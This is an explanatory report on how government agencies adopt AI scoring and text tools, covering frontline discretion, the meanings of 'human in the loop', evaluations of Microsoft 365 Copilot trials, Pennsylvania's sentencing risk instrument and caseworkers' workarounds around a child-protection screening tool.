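# Government AI tools: user needs, staff workarounds and the effectiveness of human review

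## Government AI tools, their users and what human review means

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to score cases and to produce text. Scoring tools take data about a person and return a number, a category or a recommendation. Text tools produce outputs such as a transcript of an interview, a summary of a long file or an answer to a question. Both kinds of output often go to caseworkers, police officers and benefits clerks, and governments commonly promise that one of them will check what the AI produced. How well that person can check it depends partly on the tool and partly on their working conditions.

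### Scoring tools and text-generating tools

In 2017 Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which sorted people into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, officers frequently followed the tool's recommendation. The EDPS presents this as a classic case of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice when other evidence points elsewhere. But the briefing's evidence is too weak to show bias. Observers reported that the scores guided the choice between charging a suspect and offering a rehabilitation programme, which was their intended purpose. Evidence of bias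 would have to include cases where an officer followed a score despite having good reason not to.

CANChat is a chatbot that runs on a large language model. It belongs to Canada's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, and several other departments have adopted or adapted it. According to *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's public register of AI systems, text-generating tools like this move staff discretion "from interpretation to verification". On this account, an official who used to read the file and decide what mattered now reads a summary and decides whether it is right. The claim is plausible, but it is based on the register rather than on observation of staff at work.

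Scores and summaries present different problems for a reviewer. A score is a single item that the reviewer can agree with or not. A summary contains many statements and doesn't show what it leaves out, so the reviewer can check it fully only by reading the original, which the tool was supposed to make unnecessary.

Text-generating tools seem to be much more common than scoring tools. For *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues surveyed 3,362 public employees in ten countries in March 2025. In Britain, the United States and the EU countries, 55% to 70% had used generative AI at work, compared with 25% to 32% for "decision-support AI", the survey's closest category to scoring tools. The published definition of that category refers to medical decisions, so respondents outside health care may have interpreted it loosely. The respondents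 came from an online panel and do not represent the public workforce, so the gap between the two kinds of tool is more informative than the level of use for either. Most users wanted help with emails and paperwork, while work directly with the public ranked low.

### Frontline workers and their discretion

Scoring tools may be rarer, but they are more directly involved in decisions about people. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, notes that many of the most consequential and disputed ones are used in courts, police departments, schools and welfare agencies, which political scientists call street-level bureaucracies.

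The term comes from the American political scientist Michael Lipsky, who applied it in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) to agencies where many staff deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion in how they do their jobs. A plainer name for these staff is frontline workers, meaning public employees who apply policy to individuals. Lipsky's central claim was that their combined decisions effectively become the policy. For example, a legislature sets the benefit rate and the categories of eligibility, but a clerk interprets each application.

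Lipsky gave three reasons why rules do not replace workers' discretion. He thought many situations were too complicated for a script, since no police officer could carry instructions for every hostile encounter. People also want some decisions to respond to the individual, as when a judge weighs the circumstances of an offence. Finally, discretion supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that the worker holds the key to their well-being. Adding rules does not always reduce discretion. Welfare regulations in Lipsky's day were so long, and changed so often, that staff could enforce only the most basic of them consistently.

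A shortage of time or information matters as much as complexity. Lipsky (1969), in *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, counted both among the things that frontline workers lack. An officer who breaks up a bar fight may arrest both parties because there is no time to find out who started it. A lower-court judge with tens of thousands of cases a year cannot get a full picture of each. Workers respond with shortcuts and routines. Managers often do not approve these, although the agency may depend on them to get through its work.

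Frontline workers also defend their discretion when somebody tries to remove it. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to racially integrate its housing projects, told staff to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Staff who wanted to protect their traditional clientele of elderly, poor white tenants coached favoured applicants on how to qualify as emergencies, while other people's files went missing. Around the same time, the Veterans Administration barred its hospitals from treating outpatients, except for people awaiting admission. Doctors put patients they apparently never meant to admit on the pre-admission list. When the administration later allowed outpatient care, the number on that list at one hospital fell from 122 to 73 within five months.

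Both groups bent rules, the doctors to treat the sick and the housing clerks to keep the better projects for tenants they preferred. Anyone who wants AI to limit frontline discretion, or to leave room for it, has to account for both cases.

*Budgeting Discretion* (2026) suggests that caseworkers' decisions to depart from a rule depend partly on what help is available, not only on whether the rule got the case right. Researchers used records of homelessness services in St. Louis to infer a baseline rule for who received which kind of help. When places in one kind of help opened up, caseworkers shifted their departures from the rule towards it. The rule was a statistical reconstruction, not advice shown to caseworkers, so this is only indirect evidence about AI tools. Still, it is a reason for caution with override rates, the share of cases in which a reviewer departs from a tool's recommendation.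 A low rate could mean that the recommendations were good or that the caseworker had nothing better to offer.

Governments buy scoring tools partly to make decisions more consistent, then ask a person to provide the flexibility the tool lacks. Green describes the hope as getting the best of both worlds. The two aims conflict for an individual reviewer, because being flexible means overriding the tool, and frequent overrides undo the consistency.

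### In, on and over the loop

"Keep a human in the loop" is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on public-sector AI, as Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. Officials and engineers replace the "in" with other prepositions to describe different arrangements, which are easiest to distinguish by when the person acts and what that person sees.

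| Arrangement | When the person acts | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Before each output takes effect; nothing happens without the person's decision | One case: the AI output and, in a good design, the evidence behind it |
| On the loop | While the system runs by itself, and only when something looks wrong | Alerts or a dashboard, not every case |
| Over the loop | Before launch and at intervals afterwards | The system as a whole: error rates, complaints, audit results |

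Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, defines human-in-the-loop strictly. Under its 2020 *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, no decision can go ahead without an affirmative human act, and the AI must supply enough information for an informed decision, such as the factors behind a recommendation and their weights. The Australian government's *Key terms* for AI agents adds that the human reviews inputs as well as outputs. By that definition, a caseworker who sees a risk score but not the data that went into it is not in the loop.

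Beyond this, usage is inconsistent. PDPC treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as the same thing, whereas DPEX Network's *‘Human-in-the-Loop’ Is Not a Magic Wand*, which comes from a training company, reserves "over" for governance of the whole system. The second usage is more helpful, because "on" already covers the person who watches for exceptions. "In the loop" also has more than one meaning. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines, according to Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, define it as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle", so somebody who could step in but never does might qualify. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), which deals with defence and transport, the phrase means constant physical control, as when a driver steers a car, so that definition does not fit a benefits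 clerk's work.

Some researchers think the word "loop" itself does harm. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) describe an early human-in-the-loop system from research on remotely operated machinery. Sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions back to the motors, and a human can join the circuit and steer. They argue that a decision about a person has no such circuit, because information arrives from many sources and the outcome does not routinely flow back to those sources. They also separate two meanings of "in the loop". A person in a control loop changes what happens next, while a person kept in the loop by colleagues is only told the news and is not normally expected to act on it. An agency or vendor can claim the first kind of involvement but provide only the second, which Wilson and colleagues call humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing.

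Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that in many systems called "human-in-the-loop", the human is in charge and the AI assists, so "AI-in-the-loop" would be more accurate. Wilson and colleagues find the distinction useful but object that the new label still implies a loop, which they consider imaginary.

The point about circuits seems the weaker half of the objection, since many dead metaphors are still useful and an agency could use "human review" just as emptily. The stronger half is that readers take "in the loop" to describe a person's power when it only describes their position. Wilson and colleagues would rather ask what people can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention has any meaningful effect. A careful definition can specify what a reviewer sees and when the reviewer acts, but it cannot establish whether the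 review has an effect. Nor can a stricter requirement, such as the one in regulation.govt.nz's *Organisational integration is key*, New Zealand guidance under which staff must understand an AI system well enough to question its outputs. That requirement is a good one, but evidence is needed to show whether staff meet it.

### Checking a case and controlling a system

In this report, human review means a person checking a single AI output, with the power to change or reject it. Institutional oversight means control over whether and how an agency uses the tool. A clerk who finds the same mistake in ten files can correct those files, but only someone with authority over the tool can fix or withdraw it.

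Green, who surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, proposes making institutional oversight the main safeguard instead. An agency would have to justify a tool in writing, with evidence that any proposed human check works, and could not use the tool until the public had reviewed and approved that justification. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) recommend human involvement at both levels in *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on public benefits from the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub. They want people involved in individual decisions, and they want people, including benefit recipients, to have a say in a system from early planning until it is retired.

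Committees, like individual reviewers, can lack any real influence. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

*Humans in the Loop*, from LOTI, an innovation office that works with London's councils, shows a further difficulty for officers who review single cases. They have to keep the system from counting as fully automated, a status that several laws restrict, and they also have to catch the AI's errors. Having an officer in place can look like enough for the first job, but catching errors takes time, information and authority. An agency that has filled the post may not notice that the officer lacks these and that the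 review only looks like a check.

### From the choice of a tool to the catching of an error

Governments choose an AI tool long before anyone reviews its output. In *Governing with AI*, Régis and Martin-Bariteau advise governments to redesign services around real problems before they deploy AI. In practice, that means studying the work to find a user need, which is something a worker must be able to do to get the job done, instead of starting with what the technology offers. Staff have a reason to use a tool if its output, its timing and the effort it takes suit the task. If these get in the way, staff may use the tool in ways it wasn't intended for, as the Veterans Administration doctors did with the pre-admission list, or replace it with something they like better. Human review comes after all this, and the reviewer may catch or miss the errors that remain.

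When staff replace an official tool with their own, their work falls outside the official tool's review process. A review step normally belongs to a particular tool, with its own screen, approval button and log. If a caseworker pastes interview notes into a chatbot on a personal account and copies the summary into the file, the summary looks like the caseworker's own writing, and no colleague has the task of checking it as AI output. Such use could be widespread. In the EU countries that Esnaashari and colleagues surveyed, 65% of respondents had used generative AI at work, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. Some of that gap may be approved use, since an employer may permit a product without formally adopting it, but review procedures for official tools will not cover any unapproved use.

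The other connection is the time that checking takes. If a tool saves a benefits clerk fifteen minutes a case but a proper check of its output takes ten, the real saving is five minutes. If the manager has already raised the clerk's caseload to use up all fifteen, the clerk has no time for the check and will find a shortcut, as Lipsky's judges and police officers did. The obvious shortcut is to click "approve" without checking. DLA Piper, a law firm, describes workflows in which a person is "in the loop" according to the governance document but has limited time in practice. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban make the same point about budgets, since agencies often buy AI to get through large volumes of decisions but still need staff and money for the checking. Caseloads do not always rise to absorb the saving. In the survey, 79% of users said AI had made them more productive, and 29% said it had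 raised what was expected of them.

Frequent overrides or a common workaround may mean that an agency chose the wrong tool, but this information is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Workarounds also tend to leave inaccurate records. For years, for example, the Veterans Administration's lists showed patients awaiting hospital admission, though very few of them were ever admitted.

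## Why staff take up some tools and ignore others

Researchers who study workplace computer systems often explain why people use them with one of two models. The technology acceptance model starts from what people believe about a system, while task-technology fit starts from how well the system matches their work. Both models are decades older than generative AI, but they still help explain why judges in Pennsylvania ignored a risk tool the state had spent nearly ten years preparing, and why British and Australian civil servants wanted to keep an office assistant whose benefits were hard to measure.

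### Acceptance and fit

In 1989, the information-systems researcher Fred Davis published measures of the two beliefs behind the technology acceptance model. Perceived usefulness is how far a person believes that a system would improve their job performance, and perceived ease of use is how far they believe that using it would be free of effort. In the model, workers form these beliefs when they hear about a system or try it. The beliefs shape whether they intend to use it, which in turn affects whether they do. A system that seems easier to use also seems more useful, because it leaves more time for the rest of the job.

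Davis tested measures of usefulness and ease of use on 152 users of four programs. Usefulness correlated more strongly with use, at 0.63 and 0.85 in the two parts of the study, compared with 0.45 and 0.59 for ease. Once Davis took usefulness into account, ease explained little more of the variation in use. People will put up with an awkward system if it does something they need, but ease alone gives them no reason to use one that doesn't. The correlations are probably too high, because people reported or predicted their own use alongside their opinions of the programs.

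Task-technology fit, which Dale Goodhue and Ronald Thompson set out in 1995, is the match between what a task demands and what a system supplies, allowing for the person's skills. The demands include which facts the person needs, in how much detail and by when. A close match improves performance directly, because the person can do the task better, and indirectly, because people tend to use a system they expect to help. For example, if a benefits clerk has to decide by four o'clock whether a change of address affects a claim, a tool that delivers an accurate summary of the housing rules the next morning is a poor fit, however easy it is to use.

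A worker can mistakenly believe a tool is useful and use it eagerly while it makes their work worse. For such a tool, the acceptance model would predict high use, and the fit model would predict poor results.

They also make different predictions when an agency makes a tool compulsory. Intention then no longer explains who logs on, because everybody has to. In 2000 Viswanath Venkatesh and Davis tested an extended acceptance model in four organisations, two of which required staff to use the new system. The expectations of bosses and colleagues directly affected people's intention to use the system only in those two. So the model predicts that a clerk who thinks a compulsory tool is useless will open it anyway, because the manager expects it. It is much less useful for predicting what the clerk does next, such as how carefully they read the output.

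Goodhue and Thompson reasoned that the less choice people have about using a system, the more their performance depends on how well it suits their tasks and the less on how much they use it. If so, forcing staff to use a badly matched tool should make their work worse, even if usage figures are high.

"Compulsory" can also mean different things in government. An agency can require a score for every case, or require the worker to read the score, respond to it or follow it. Pennsylvania told its courts to consult a new risk tool and generated the output automatically for each eligible case, but no one had to follow the advice.

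### Pennsylvania's sentencing instrument

In 2010 the Pennsylvania legislature ordered a risk assessment tool for use at sentencing. The state's Sentencing Commission, an agency that promotes fairer and more uniform sentences, developed the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in response. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) describes the tool and the judges who ignored it.

The instrument adds up points for facts such as a defendant's age, gender, previous convictions and current offence. A defendant under 21 gets five points for age, for example, and one over 49 gets none. The total runs from 0 to 18 and places the defendant at low, typical or high risk of a new conviction within three years of release. For low-risk and high-risk defendants, the instrument recommends that the judge seek more information, which typically means ordering a pre-sentence investigation report on the defendant's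 background. The commission hoped these reports would help judges identify people suited to alternative sentences. It also expected the tool to even out large differences between counties in how often judges ordered reports.

With this design, the tool could affect the sentence only if it changed whether the judge ordered a report and the report then changed the judge's mind.

Between 2017 and 2019 the commission received more than 100 public testimonies about the tool, overwhelmingly negative. Civil liberties groups, academics and community organisations argued that it would reproduce racial bias, while probation officers objected to the extra work. Commission staff said the law required them to produce something, so they removed the most controversial parts one at a time. They switched from predicting rearrest to reconviction because critics argued that racial profiling by police distorts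 arrest figures. They also dropped a separate scale for violent crime after outside reviewers at Carnegie Mellon University found too many false positives.

The biggest change was to what judges saw. An earlier version showed the defendant's score and how it compared with other people's. The final version showed a small text box that gave the same label, "Additional Information", for both low-risk and high-risk defendants, and "NA" for everyone in between.

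The commission launched this version in July 2020. Pruss later interviewed 15 criminal court judges, three probation officers and four current or former commission staff. (The paper gives the total as 23, but these groups add up to 22.) Only two of the judges said they consulted the instrument regularly, and neither could remember it ever affecting their decision to order a report. Five called it "useless" or "worthless". This is consistent with the commission's own analysis, which found that judges ordered reports at much the same rate after the launch as before.

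Pruss traces the failure to three features of the organisations involved. The first is county habits. Some judges ordered a report for every trial case, some only for serious cases and some almost never, and none of those interviewed wanted to change. Their habits reflected how useful they found the reports, whose contents vary by county. In many counties, including Philadelphia and Allegheny, the two most populous, the reports contained information a judge could get by talking to the defendant. Nearly half of the judges did not find the reports helpful, so they had little reason to follow a notice advising them to order one.

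The commission's concessions were another cause. To address critics' fears, it removed the score, which judges might have found informative. It also applied the tool to the decision to order a report rather than to the sentence itself, partly because that was less controversial. More than half of the judges would have preferred different information, such as the effect of particular sentences on reoffending or an explanation of how the tool reached its result.

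The last cause was poor communication. The notice appeared on a form that judges routinely receive at sentencing, yet several asked Pruss to show them where it was. Another judge, unable to believe that their county used such a tool, phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The commission had planned six months of training from January 2020, but the pandemic derailed it. The pandemic was probably not the only problem, though, since one judge was attending an online training session in the background while talking to Pruss.

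A simpler explanation would be that judges distrust algorithms. Algorithm aversion is reluctance to take algorithmic advice even where it would help, and some of the judges did sound averse. About half worried that the tool ignored the defendant's humanity, others raised concerns about racial bias, and one said within seconds that they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot".

But distrust is not enough to explain why judges ignored the tool. They mostly raised these objections later in the interview, when Pruss asked about further concerns. A narrow majority supported risk assessment at some stage of the criminal process, and most said they complied with the state's sentencing guidelines, which restrict them far more than an advisory notice does. Four were outspoken advocates of risk assessment, but only one of them regularly consulted the commission's tool. Some worked in counties where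 reports already included a more detailed assessment, which one called "shinier and faster". Fear of surveillance, which other researchers have found behind police and court resistance to algorithms, is also a poor explanation, because managers were not using the tool to monitor judges. Aversion seems the wrong term too, because it means turning down advice that would help, and it is hard to see how this notice would have helped.

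Pruss approached 86 judges, and the 15 who agreed to take part came from five of the state's 67 counties. Some joined because earlier participants recommended it. The 15 probably knew more about risk tools than most judges, and some who declined said they did so because they didn't know the instrument. This bias strengthens the main finding, since judges with less interest were even less likely to use the tool, but it weakens the account of judges' motives, because the less interested judges may have been more hostile to algorithms. Pruss also campaigns against such technology and, to help shape the questions, hired two consultants from a group that had testified against the instrument. However, the commission, which did not share this opposition, also found no effect on report orders.

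Ignoring the tool may even have spared some defendants harm. A report can take 60 days or longer, so a low-risk defendant facing a short sentence might have spent more time in jail waiting for one. Campaigners counted the weakened tool as a victory. But years of hearings had made it less objectionable without making it more useful to judges, who needed to choose a sentence and got advice only about ordering reports.

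### How needs get lost before staff see a tool

Pennsylvania's commission was following a legal order, but agencies that choose their own tools can also lose track of what staff need. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) suggest some reasons in *Studying Up Public Sector AI*. They interviewed 16 people at three American public agencies about how their agencies decide to build or buy AI. Twelve were agency leaders or research and development staff, two managed frontline services, and two were frontline workers.

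Leaders and developers who favoured new tools expected frontline workers to have concerns, and described efforts to "convince" them of the tools' value. But when researchers spoke to frontline workers who had tried the tools, their concerns had different causes from those that leaders and developers had assumed. Such misunderstandings can leave problems unsolved. If a caseworker says that a score arrives too late to affect the decision, and a manager mistakes this for fear of technology, the agency may respond with training, which won't fix the delay.

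Disagreement extended beyond front-line staff to leaders and scientists inside the agencies. Some of them wanted more discussion of technical design choices and more contact with the public, but colleagues sometimes ignored or questioned them. Participants thought most of those colleagues wanted to expand the use of AI.

Outside pressures made it harder to examine a tool before adopting it. Participants said their contracts gave private vendors little incentive to be open about how they had developed and evaluated their models. Others feared that a tool meant to help frontline workers could be used in court as evidence for or against the agency, yet they had little contact with legal experts when creating or adopting tools. Most also felt unequipped to involve the people their agency served. They didn't know which groups to approach or how to build lasting relationships with them.

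The researchers identified 19 suitable agencies. Three took part, and the researchers' contacts there decided whom they met. The two frontline workers came through a contact at one agency. So the study is good evidence that leaders can misread objections, but it provides little evidence of how often they do.

A project in Finland shows that correctly identifying a need does not guarantee that it will be met. Claims specialists there, who decide on welfare benefits, have to search many scattered guidance documents that keep changing. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *Generative AI projects persist in public administration*, an innovation team tried to help them with a decision support tool based on a large language model. Two researchers followed the work for nearly a year and a half. The tool was not accurate, precise or consistent enough, but the project continued.

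*Shaky Technology, Steady Momentum* (Choroszewicz and Rannisto, 2026) identifies nine recurring justifications for the project. Five were about the tool itself: that it would be efficient, save money, improve staff well-being and treat citizens more fairly, and that people wanted it. The other four were that speed, boldness and experimentation are good in themselves and that setbacks are normal. Efficiency, well-being and fairness worked especially well together, perhaps because each appealed to something that a Nordic welfare agency already values. All three described what the tool would do once it worked, so poor results in the meantime did not refute them.

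As the promises proved hard to keep, the team began to look for the problem in how users wrote their prompts, how much training they had, how the agency formatted its documents and whether the organisation was ready for AI. Some of this may have been fair, since badly organised documents do make retrieval harder. But it changed the standard of success, because the team was now asking claims specialists and their organisation to adapt to a tool that was supposed to adapt to the specialists' work.

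Claims specialists were in a weak position to object. They worked under controlled routines with little tolerance for error, while the innovators could experiment freely and asserted their own authority over the tool's design. Nobody could say exactly why the system failed, so it was hard to agree on what would justify stopping. The team could also reasonably hope that the next language model would fix the problem, since models were improving quickly, but Choroszewicz and Rannisto report that this hope proved wrong several times.

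This is one project, and the researchers studied why it continued rather than whether a different design would have worked. It would still have helped to agree with the specialists beforehand on how accurate the tool had to be to be worth using, and on a deadline for reaching that accuracy.

### Trials of general office assistants

The office assistant is designed for general use, whereas the Finnish tool was designed for one job. Microsoft 365 Copilot puts a large language model inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, where it drafts text, summarises documents and meetings, and searches files. Several governments have run large trials of it. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports the biggest British trial, and the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024) reports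 the biggest Australian one.

Three departments ran their own evaluations. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) is the most informative about time, because it combined diaries with observation. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) included a large comparison group of staff without the tool. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) compared what people expected with what they got.

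| Trial | Sample | Take-up | Reported time saved | How the evaluators measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service, UK, late 2024 | 20,000 licences in 12 organisations; 7,115 survey responses | About 80% used it at least once in 30 days | 26 minutes a day | Users chose a time band; evaluators took the midpoint |
| Department for Business and Trade, UK, late 2024 | 1,000 licences; 300 diaries | 64% in an average week; about 30% on an average working day | From 1.3 hours gained on a drafting task to 0.6 hours lost on a scheduling task | Users estimated each task with and without Copilot; 11 observed sessions as a check |
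| Department for Work and Pensions, UK, October 2024 to March 2025 | 3,549 licences; 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users surveyed | 65% of users said daily | 19 minutes, averaged over eight tasks | Users and non-users reported how long they spent on each task |
| Digital Transformation Agency, Australia, early 2024 | About 5,765 licences in 56 agencies; 831 responses to the final survey | One in three used it daily | Around an hour a day on summaries, first drafts and searches | Users' own estimates |
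| Australian Treasury, mid-2024 | 218 staff | Most used it two or three times a week or less | Not measured | Surveys and focus groups |

The British results overlap because both departments took part in the cross-government trial, so the agreement among the three reports is weaker confirmation than it appears. All five trials tested the product as it was in 2024 or early 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since.

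Reported take-up depends heavily on how it is defined, and a tool can have a high adoption rate but still play a small part in most people's work. The Government Digital Service reported take-up of about 80%, counting a licence holder as active after a single use in 30 days. The Department for Business and Trade also counted individual actions and found an average of 72 per user over 63 working days, or little more than one a day.

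How well Copilot suited the task explains much of the variation in its use within the trials. Staff used it mostly for meetings, emails and documents. In the cross-government trial, the share of licence holders who used it in Teams peaked at 71%, compared with 23% in Excel and 24% in PowerPoint. Interviewees at the Department for Business and Trade thought it suited human resources, communications and commercial roles better than legal and policy work, where context and exact wording matter more. At the Department for Work and Pensions, staff often didn't use it for tasks they already knew well.

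Staff rarely ignored tools because they were hard to use. Users at the Department for Work and Pensions generally found Copilot intuitive, and 95% were satisfied with its performance, but some forgot it was there or were too busy to experiment with it. Managers and enthusiastic colleagues encouraged staff there to use it, while at the Department for Business and Trade a hesitant line manager could put staff off.

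Some participants in the Australian Treasury's Copilot trial were so discouraged when it fell short of their high expectations that they gave up on it. Before the trial, only 6% expected Copilot to help with a quarter of their workload or less. Afterwards, 59% said it had helped with no more than that. Staff also found that it performed worse than AI products they had used elsewhere, partly because of the department's security restrictions. Securing an approved product can therefore give staff a reason to prefer an unapproved one.

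### Why reported savings and productivity differ

Saving time on a task raises productivity only if the person produces more or better work in the same hours. None of these trials measured output across a whole job. They mostly asked people to estimate how much time they had saved, and the results are sensitive to how evaluators process the answers.

The Government Digital Service asked users to estimate their time saved by choosing a band, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to more than an hour. It counted each person at the midpoint of their band, and people in the top band at 60 minutes. The average across all users was 26 minutes a day, which the report converts into 13 working days a year. Capping the top band at 60 minutes keeps the estimate down. The bigger uncertainty is whether people can judge to within a few minutes how long their day would have taken without the tool.

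Time savings reported separately for each task can mislead when added together. *Key insights*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, puts the daily savings at 1.1 hours for summarising, 1.0 for writing a first draft and 0.8 for searching. These add up to nearly three hours a day, which is hard to believe when only a third of staff used the tool daily. The agency warns that the figures are probably an upper bound, since they assume that staff do each task every day.

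The 19-minute figure from the Department for Work and Pensions is the mean of eight task estimates, ranging from 9 minutes for meeting summaries to 26 for searching, although the report calls it an average saving per day. The eight estimates add up to 155 minutes, which can't be a typical daily total because most users estimated that they saved less than an hour. The safest reading is that users reported spending less time than non-users on each of these tasks, but the survey can't establish how much less.

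The department's comparison group is an improvement on the other surveys, but staff had not received licences at random, and users were much keener on AI than non-users. Adjusting for interest in AI raised the estimate from 10 to 12 minutes to 19. The department suggests that enthusiasts may spend longer on some tasks anyway, which would hide part of the benefit. However, it asked people about their initial interest after they had used Copilot, so a good experience could have influenced their answers. The estimate is not very secure, because adjusting for this one variable raised it by more than half.

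Evaluators at the Department for Business and Trade accounted for the new work that a new tool creates. Staff recorded how long each task took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it. If someone spent half an hour brainstorming with Copilot and estimated that it would have taken two and a half hours alone, the raw saving would be two hours. But if that person would never have done the task without Copilot, or threw the output away, the evaluators counted the half hour as a loss.

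The correction cut average savings from 2.1 hours to 0.5 for brainstorming and from 2.0 to 0.6 for data analysis. Among the tasks with a raw saving of more than an hour, the saving for drafting documents fell least, from 1.5 hours to 1.3, which suggests that people used Copilot there for work they had to do anyway. The method may overcorrect because it treats every extra task as wasted time, and an extra half hour of brainstorming may be worth having. Even so, most of the raw saving on several tasks came from work that people would not otherwise have done or from output they did not use.

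The same department then watched six staff with Copilot and five without do short exercises. An analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Exercise | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with (out of 5) | Accuracy without (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising two reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4.0 |
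| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5.0 |

With two or three people in each group, one weak performer could produce any of these gaps, so the numbers don't show how large the effect is. They still give some reason to be cautious about self-reports. The diaries showed a time saving on data analysis, but Copilot users in the exercise were slower and less accurate at it. They produced slides faster but much less accurately. Someone who finishes a slide eight minutes early can truthfully report a saving, even if a colleague later spends longer than that correcting it.

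Checking the output also takes time. Australian participants said verifying and editing it cancelled some of the gain, and up to 7% said Copilot had added time to an activity. One user at the Department for Work and Pensions checked Copilot's output for relevance and felt it would have been better to do the job manually from the start.

At that department, 89% of those who saved time said they used it for other work tasks, and about 60% used some of it to improve quality or plan ahead. Staff at the Department for Business and Trade mentioned using saved time for strategic work, training sessions and lunchtime walks. These may all be good uses, but few of them would show up in a count of finished work.

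Colleagues and managers gave conflicting accounts of whether AI tools made staff more productive. In the Department for Business and Trade trial, colleagues without licences saw no improvement in productivity. The department found no robust evidence of improvement either, though it had collected little data on productivity. At the Australian Treasury, 63% of users thought Copilot had improved work processes, compared with 41% of their managers. In a trial across the Australian government, however, about 65% of managers saw their teams become more productive. That figure deserves some caution because 61% of managers in the trial could not confidently tell which work Copilot had produced.

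Enthusiasts probably raise the averages. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix B* reports that 73% of respondents were already optimistic about Copilot before the trial. The Department for Business and Trade tried to avoid this bias by assigning about 30% of its licences at random, but those staff returned only 18% of the diaries, so they were roughly half as likely to respond as the volunteers. Respondents in the two groups were equally satisfied, which is mildly reassuring, but we don't know how satisfied the random recipients who did not respond were.

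Most of this evidence includes few frontline workers. The Department for Work and Pensions gave no licences to Jobcentre staff, and service delivery staff made up about 5% of Australian survey responses but 25% of the workforce. The cross-government British trial included operational staff such as caseworkers, who were among the most satisfied users, but it relied on the same self-reports. More direct evidence about frontline work comes from narrower products, such as the child-protection, asylum and social-work tools that later sections cover.

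Office assistants were also optional. A civil servant who found Copilot poor at spreadsheets could go back to doing them by hand, and this would show up only as lower usage. Caseworkers cannot opt out as openly when their agency requires a score or a form in every case.

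## How staff work around a tool they are required to use

When an agency requires staff to use a tool, it usually enforces only what a computer can log, such as whether a screener ran the score or a nurse scanned the label. Staff still decide what to type in, how carefully to read the result and where to keep the information they rely on, so they can meet the requirement and still avoid much of its effect.

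*Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) draws on some 300 articles about hospitals, call centres, factories and public agencies to explain how workarounds happen. Alter defines a workaround as any goal-driven change people make to the way they work to get past an obstacle, such as a broken scanner, an awkward procedure or a manager's expectations. An honest mistake doesn't count, because it has no goal. Fraud and a nurse's shortcut in an emergency can both count, so calling something a workaround doesn't settle whether the person was right to do it.

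### One screening decision, step by step

In Alter's sequence, people bring goals to a job that already has rules, targets and monitoring. They meet an obstacle, think of ways around it, weigh the benefits against the risks, act and face the consequences. Child-protection screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, illustrates every step. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, report about 37.5 hours of observation and interviews with nine call screeners and four supervisors there. (The project was separate from Kawakami's later interviews with agency leaders.)

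Screeners answer calls from teachers, relatives and others who suspect child abuse or neglect. Since 2016 they have run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses administrative records to score the risk that the county will later remove the child from home, on a scale of 1 to 20. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. A score of 18 or more makes an investigation the default, and a supervisor who disagrees must file an override with a written explanation.

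The following example combines accounts from several workers, none of whom described every step. Suppose two separated parents keep reporting each other during a custody dispute. Screeners called these "retaliation reports". Repeated referrals can push up the score, and one screener said the score would eventually call for an investigation, whatever the latest report was about.

The screeners mainly wanted to keep children safe in the near term. The tool predicts removal from the home within two years, which some of them considered the wrong basis for deciding whether to investigate a call. Their aims still overlapped with those of their employer, the county's human services department, which wants the tool to help screeners miss fewer dangerous situations, spare low-risk families an intrusive investigation and use data more consistently (Allegheny County DHS, 2024).

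In the custody dispute, the screener faces a high score for a child they believe is safe. What they can do about it depends on what they know about the tool. The county had told staff little because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. Staff tried to learn how the tool worked by betting on what a score would be, discussing surprising scores across the office, and sometimes running the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. They worked out that past referrals raised the score, but some wrongly thought that having more children in the family did too.

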